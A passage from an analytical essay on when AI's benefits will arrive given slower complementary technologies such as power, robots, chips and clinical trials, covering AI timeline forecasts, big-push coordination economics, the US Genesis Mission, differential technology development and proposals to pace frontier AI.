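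If AI halved the time for data and training, that chain would shrink to five and a half years. But the factory would still take six, because the grid connection and the production line would not be ready sooner. To finish earlier, the company would have to speed up both. A technology that is the main cause of delay today may therefore no longer affect the finish date after one breakthrough.

The same arithmetic applies to chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that expanding chip production depends on a chain of specialised tools, which companies can't build all at once because some are needed to make others. Spending a hundred times as much would not build such a chain a hundred times faster.

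A lead time starts when somebody decides to build, which may be long before or long after AI arrives. A power line that takes ten years will be ready in 2036 if work starts in 2026. If the utility waits until powerful AI is proven in 2030, the line will be ready in 2040, unless AI can speed up permits and construction. Much of the work on these technologies has already begun, so adding all their lead times to the arrival date of AI would give too late a date.

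Uncertainty makes even a well-planned project late on average. For example, if three independent chains of work each have an even chance of finishing within seven years, the chance that all three do is one in eight.

### What current forecasts predict

Forecasts for "AGI" differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different achievements. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the leading AI company will have an "automated coder", AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

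One of their methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thinks that in August 2026 AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as productive. He expects the gain (the speed-up minus 1) to double every five months, and an automated coder to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would take 21 months to rise from 1 to 19, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as productive in August, the same method gives May 2029. An error of that size is possible because much of the evidence comes from surveys in which employees estimate their own speed-up.

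In November the group moved its dates earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

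This forecast deserves attention, but its exact year is not very reliable. It depends heavily on one uncertain assessment of one company, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors. Their earlier dates have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months.

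None of these milestones involves physical work. Even the group's more demanding one, AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, does not include robotics. The August model also leaves out any speedup AI might bring to chip design and production, although Lifland and Halstead adjust their personal forecasts for it. Halstead also allows for delays from unknown work that has to happen in sequence, by making the step from automated coder to top-expert AI take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. Forecasts that depend on building power stations or running clinical trials need a much larger allowance for such delays.

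The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about a different kind of AGI. It must outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's median date is 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, according to the institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Together, these figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The definition allows AI that is too expensive for most uses and doesn't cover physical work.

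Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, comes closer to including a second technology. Its question about the first general AI system requires one system to hold a long conversation without revealing that it is a machine, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car when connected to suitable robot hardware. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported that forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By July, the median shown in Metaculus's own list of questions was October 2032. However, the question requires only one robot that can assemble a model car in a test, which is far short of having millions of affordable robots that can build houses.

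| Forecast | What has to happen | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Robots, energy and biotechnology |
| Metaculus | One system passes mental tests and assembles a model car | 50% by late 2032 | Cost, and the number of robots |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Physical work |
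| Bayesian Investor | Robots do general work as well as a typical person | Around 2030 | Time to build enough robots |
| Brooks | Humanoid robots with minimal dexterity make a profit | After 2035 | Other kinds of robot |
| Amodei | Biology advances by 50 to 100 years | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Who builds the laboratories |

The two robot forecasts differ on what is left to do. Bayesian Investor thinks that the software mainly needs more data and computing, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. Brooks thinks robots still lack a way to learn from touch. For energy, the most detailed forecasts are of how much electricity data centres will use, so they give little indication of when supply will be large enough to double material output.

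Some predictions are too vague to use. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Benaich handles predictions with several conditions better, marking them against all the conditions and not just the easiest. By that standard, two of his ten predictions from the previous year were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

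### Whether forecasters are usually too early or too late

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI by the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

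Forecasts about machines in the physical world have a very different record. The Gradient cites a review by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. By 2023, 27 had come due, and all were wrong.

The two records are not equally informative, since one covers 18 months and the other six decades, and today's robots learn in ways that older ones couldn't. But if both patterns continue, AI will arrive earlier than forecasters expect, and technologies that depend on the physical world will arrive later. The gap between the two would then be longer than the forecasts imply.

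Long extrapolations have been wrong before. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and thought in general. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025.

Which technology comes last also depends on the AI forecast. In the earlier example, robotics needs 20 years of work, starting at the end of 2026, and AI triples the pace. If AI arrives at the end of 2027, robotics is ready in early 2034, or in 2037 if five of the 20 years are waiting that AI can't shorten. If AI arrives in 2050, people finish the work on robots without it in 2046, four years before AI is ready.

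### Why one date is misleading

A benefit that has no value until every part works will arrive only when the last part is ready, but few benefits are like that. In the opening example, there is only a 3% chance that all five technologies are ready by 2035, but a 50% chance that at least three are and a 97% chance that at least one is. Each could bring some benefit without the others.

Readiness is also a matter of degree. Those 27 failed predictions were about cars that could drive themselves, but over the same years ordinary cars gained automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. A robot that needs help with one job in twelve can already be worth having in a laundry, but not in a home where someone might fall.

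Different benefits could arrive many years apart. If AI that can do a biologist's thinking arrives in 2027, people could use it to write better software that year. A drug it designs in 2028 would reach patients in 2038 if clinical development still takes ten years, or in 2033 if it takes five. If robots become good enough in 2032 and production then doubles every year, they could do 1% of the world's manual work by about 2042. That might lower the price of some factory goods, but not of most houses.

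## Whether the progress has to be coordinated deliberately

A company that builds robots before there is enough electricity to run them may go bankrupt while it waits, and so may a company that builds power stations for robots nobody has made yet. Both might hold back, even though both would profit if they built at the same time. This problem is the main economic argument for having someone coordinate joint progress, and economists call the solution a "big push".

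### The big push

Paul Rosenstein-Rodan made the argument in 1943 about the poorer countries of eastern and south-eastern Europe. He reasoned that a single large shoe factory would fail because its workers would spend only a little of their wages on shoes. If many different factories opened together, each would find customers among the others' workers. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny worked out mathematically when this is true in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989).

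Suppose a robot maker and a power plant builder each gain 5 if both invest. If only one invests, it loses 6 and the other gets nothing. Once both have invested, neither wants to back out and give up 5. But if neither has invested, neither wants to start alone and lose 6. Both situations are stable, so two countries with the same technology and resources could end up in different ones.

Each firm can expect to profit from investing only if it thinks the other is at least 55% likely to invest. If there are five firms, one for each technology, and the investment pays off only when all five invest, each firm has to be about 86% sure that each of the other four will invest.

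The trap is probably less common than this example suggests. In Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's simplest model it can't occur, because a factory that loses money lowers total income, which gives other firms less reason to invest. The trap needs something extra, such as a railway that pays for itself only if enough factories use it. A modern equivalent is a power line to a new industrial area.

Firms can also escape the trap by themselves. If the robot maker builds first and the power builder can see this, the power builder chooses between 5 and nothing, so it builds too. This fails if the power station takes five years to build and the robot maker can't afford an idle factory for that long. In that case the robot maker could sign a contract to pay for the power even if it doesn't use any. A government could also promise to cover the power builder's loss if no robots appear. If both firms believe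 the promise, both invest and the government pays nothing.

### When inventors and users both underinvest

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a different problem in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1995): the inventor and the users of a general-purpose technology each invest too little, because each receives only part of what their own improvements are worth. A general-purpose technology is one that is used across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

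For example, a robot maker could spend 6 developing a better arm worth 10, but its customers would bargain for half of that value. That would leave the robot maker with 5, so it doesn't develop the arm. A warehouse could spend 6 rearranging its shelves for robots, which would also be worth 10, but the robot maker would raise its prices and take half. Neither improvement happens, although each is worth 4 more than it costs.

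Confidence is enough to solve the big-push problem but not this one, because the robot maker would lose 1 on the arm even if it were certain the warehouse would invest. The two firms have to share the costs, or somebody else has to pay part of them. A large, reliable customer can also help, as the American military and space programme did by buying most of the early integrated circuits.

Users also benefit from one another's purchases. When a warehouse buys robots, the robot maker has more reason to improve them, which helps other warehouses, but no warehouse takes this into account when it decides whether to buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that markets develop general-purpose technologies too little and too late. Their argument doesn't show how large the shortfall is, or which of the five technologies it affects most.

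### The case for relying on prices

Shortages attract money without any planning. Charles Jones points out that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. In the research example with σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in analysis raises the value of one more experiment almost fourfold. If laboratories charge what an experiment is worth, investors have a strong reason to build more laboratories.

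A planner, by contrast, has to guess what will be scarce years from now. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, which developed specialized computers for AI based on logical rules. It cost roughly $400 million over a decade, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialized ones.

Bottlenecks also change as technology improves. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026) gives the example of lithium-ion batteries, which became practical once lighter materials and better chemistry arrived together. Designers could then build smartphones and other small devices, but overheating, charging speed and supplies of critical minerals became the new bottlenecks. A ten-year plan to remove the original bottleneck would have been out of date before it ended.

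Prices work badly in some situations, though. When regulators ration grid connections by queue, a customer with an urgent need can't pay more to go first. Firms underinvest in anything their competitors can copy, such as better tests for drugs. And investors can't legally buy a change in the law.

### Private money and power for data centres

So far, evidence from data centres supports the view that prices can coordinate the progress. AI companies have paid for gas turbines on their own sites, and data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors. These agreements resemble the contract between the robot maker and the power builder, but because they are conditional, the reactor companies still carry much of the risk.

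Money has been much less effective at shortening the wait for a grid connection or gaining local residents' support. The buyers are also unusually rich, and a builder of cheap houses couldn't pay nearly as much for electricity. These investments show that private firms can coordinate chips with power when AI companies urgently need both, but they are little evidence that firms will do the same for robots and power, where most of the customers don't exist yet.

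### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the American government's largest attempt to coordinate AI with other fields of research. President Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. The plan is to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and data on one platform and to double the productivity of American research within ten years, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

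The Genesis Mission covers most of the five technologies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 new awards worth $159 million, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. One team will simulate a fusion device, and others will design enzymes, rugged microchips, and ways to extract rare earths. Trump's order also required the department to review the country's robotic laboratories, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

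Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. A doubling would be an extraordinary achievement for a research programme, but it is only a fifth of the tenfold acceleration Benjamin Jones uses to define transformative AI.

The Genesis Mission's budget is small compared with private spending. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion. The total is about 2% of what four American companies planned to spend on data centres in 2025. Much of the companies' $2.5 billion is computing time and access to AI models. Google, for instance, promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to AIP.

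Some of the government's share isn't new money either. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* says most of the award money comes from the Department of Energy's regular budget. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, interviewed Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who learned in January that the government was ending the programme that had funded him. Isaacs then won a Genesis grant to design genomes with AI. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds.

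This dispute matters because experiments are the weak link, and moving money from them to AI could weaken them further. In the research example, suppose analysis is already 100 times as plentiful as experiments. Cutting experiments by 10% would lower output by about 10%, and doubling analysis would recover only about half a percentage point. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, makes a similar point in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. He says the mission should be part of a larger research portfolio and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

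It is too early to judge the results. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that officials presented the platform in July 2026 with a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The Department of Energy's account of the first year emphasises new capabilities and partnerships and gives no figure for research productivity. But most of the teams won their awards only in July, so the lack of discoveries by December is weak evidence of whether the mission will work.

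Like any public coordinator, the mission can solve the big-push problem only if firms believe the government's promises, and Congress votes on budgets every year. Both chambers have already rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil wants Congress to establish the mission in law with support from both parties, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Until that happens, a company planning a ten-year investment would be unwise to rely on the mission.

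A public coordinator can still do some things that markets do badly. Gil told FedScoop that preparing government datasets for AI takes a huge amount of work and that many scientific instruments need upgrading. The national laboratories own the datasets and the instruments, and no outside investor would profit from improving them.

Whoever coordinates also chooses which benefits to pursue. Patrick McCray, a historian of science, compared Trump's letter to his science adviser with the two letters Roosevelt wrote to his own adviser in the 1940s. McCray told Riddle that Roosevelt explicitly wanted to fight disease and lengthen lives, whereas the current administration puts much more emphasis on getting ahead.

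### Two proposals for complements

Pearl and Badgi of CSIS recommend government action over the next few years to add transmission lines and speed up permits and grid connections for data centres. For the longer term, they want Congress to pass a law that would provide about $2.7 billion for quantum computing, which they hope will reduce AI's energy use and help discover materials and drugs.

The near-term proposals are more convincing, because governments already control permits and much of the planning of power lines. Legislators can speed up the processing of applications without predicting which technology will win. Quantum computing may deserve the money as research, but it wouldn't soon relieve shortages of grid connections, memory chips, robot data or places in clinical trials. Pearl and Badgi themselves don't expect large, reliable quantum computers until late in the decade.

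The World Economic Forum expects companies to do more of the coordinating. It studied five combinations of technologies in five industries and found that, as the technologies spread, the hard part became fitting them together across teams, processes and partners. It advises firms to gain an advantage by "orchestrating" what other firms supply.

For example, the British energy supplier Octopus Energy runs software that can control more than 400,000 household devices, including car chargers and batteries made by different companies. It charges the cars when power is cheap. Research by the Centre for Net Zero found that this saved customers an average of £343 a year and cut their peak demand by 42%. CMR Surgical instead designed its surgical robot to fit into existing operating theatres.

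These cases show that private firms can coordinate several technologies without a national plan. But the World Economic Forum chose companies that had succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often firms succeed. The companies were also combining existing products, which is easier than persuading several industries to build new factories at the same time.

### Why the risks could come before the benefits

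The order in which technologies arrive also affects how dangerous they are. Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because AI has to improve nearly every link in a chain to produce large benefits, whereas someone can do great harm by breaking one. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Under the formula for complements, damage to one task can lower output far more than an improvement to one task raises it. In an economy with 20 equally important tasks and a σ of 0.3, output rises by about 2% if AI makes one task ten times as productive, but falls by about 65% if an attack makes one task a tenth as productive. The 65% figure assumes that nobody can repair the damage or work around it, so it describes the first days after an attack better than the following year.

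However, attackers have weak links too. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to design a virus, obtain materials, grow it and release it, and software can do only part of this. Jones's argument is strongest for hacking, which is almost entirely digital. The gap between risks and benefits would also be shorter if Bayesian Investor is right that machines will take over the remaining tasks much sooner than Jones expects.

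Jones thinks the risks justify far more spending on safety. In the slides for his talk in May, he values preventing one death at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. He acknowledges that the calculation ignores how well the spending would work. But even spending that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth about 0.5% of GDP a year, more than the $100 billion (a third of 1%) that he considers easy to justify. Future Economist, a newsletter whose author attended a lecture by Jones in Berkeley, gives the early arrival of harms as another reason for such spending.

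### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes three kinds of protective technology. Some make a risky technology safer, some defend against its misuse, and some are safer substitutes for it.

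Applying this principle to the five technologies involves more than holding algorithms back until the other four catch up, because what each technology can do also matters. Cheap robotic laboratories would speed up drug research, but they would also make it easier to produce a dangerous virus. Better vaccine factories would help patients without helping attackers much.

Protective technologies also have slow parts. AI may find a flaw in a program within minutes, but thousands of organisations then have to install the correction, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't installed it. A vaccine designed in a day still needs a trial and a factory. Governments that want protection in time therefore have to start early on whatever takes longest. Like other planners, they also struggle to predict which technologies will matter. Some technologies are hard to classify as protective or harmful,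 such as a tool that finds software flaws, which helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

### Calls to pace frontier AI

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*

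Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

Agreeing to slow down is harder than agreeing to invest together. Suppose two AI companies each gain 5 if both slow down, and nothing if both race. If only one slows down, it loses 6 and the other gains 8. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so trusting the other's good intentions isn't enough. Outside evaluators could reveal who was breaking an agreement, but somebody would still have to enforce it. A company abroad that never signed could also keep racing.

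Critics of a pause object that it would delay the benefits, but it would delay some more than others. If AI arrives a year late, a drug that only AI could design starts its trials a year late. In the earlier robotics example, where AI triples the pace of the work, a one-year delay in AI delays robots by eight months. A power line already under construction might not be delayed at all. If the pause applied only to training new models, people could keep using existing ones, so many digital benefits could continue to spread.

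A delay could still lead to millions of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.07 percentage points, it would save about as many lives on average, without counting future generations. The one-tenth and 0.07-point figures are only illustrations. Nobody knows how much a delay would lower the risk, and it might raise the risk if it gave the lead to a less careful developer.

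A pause in training could also end with a dangerous jump in capability. If the supply of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause, companies would have about six times as much by the end and could quickly train much larger models. Supporters of a pause can reply that it would give defenders two years to prepare, though this would help only if defenders used the time.

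Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety, which would slow the growth in computing power. If companies spent $350 billion a year on data centres and half of that went on chips, raising $100 billion a year would take a tax of about 57%, even if they bought as many chips as before. The rate would be lower now that spending has risen, but a tax in one country could drive data centres to another.
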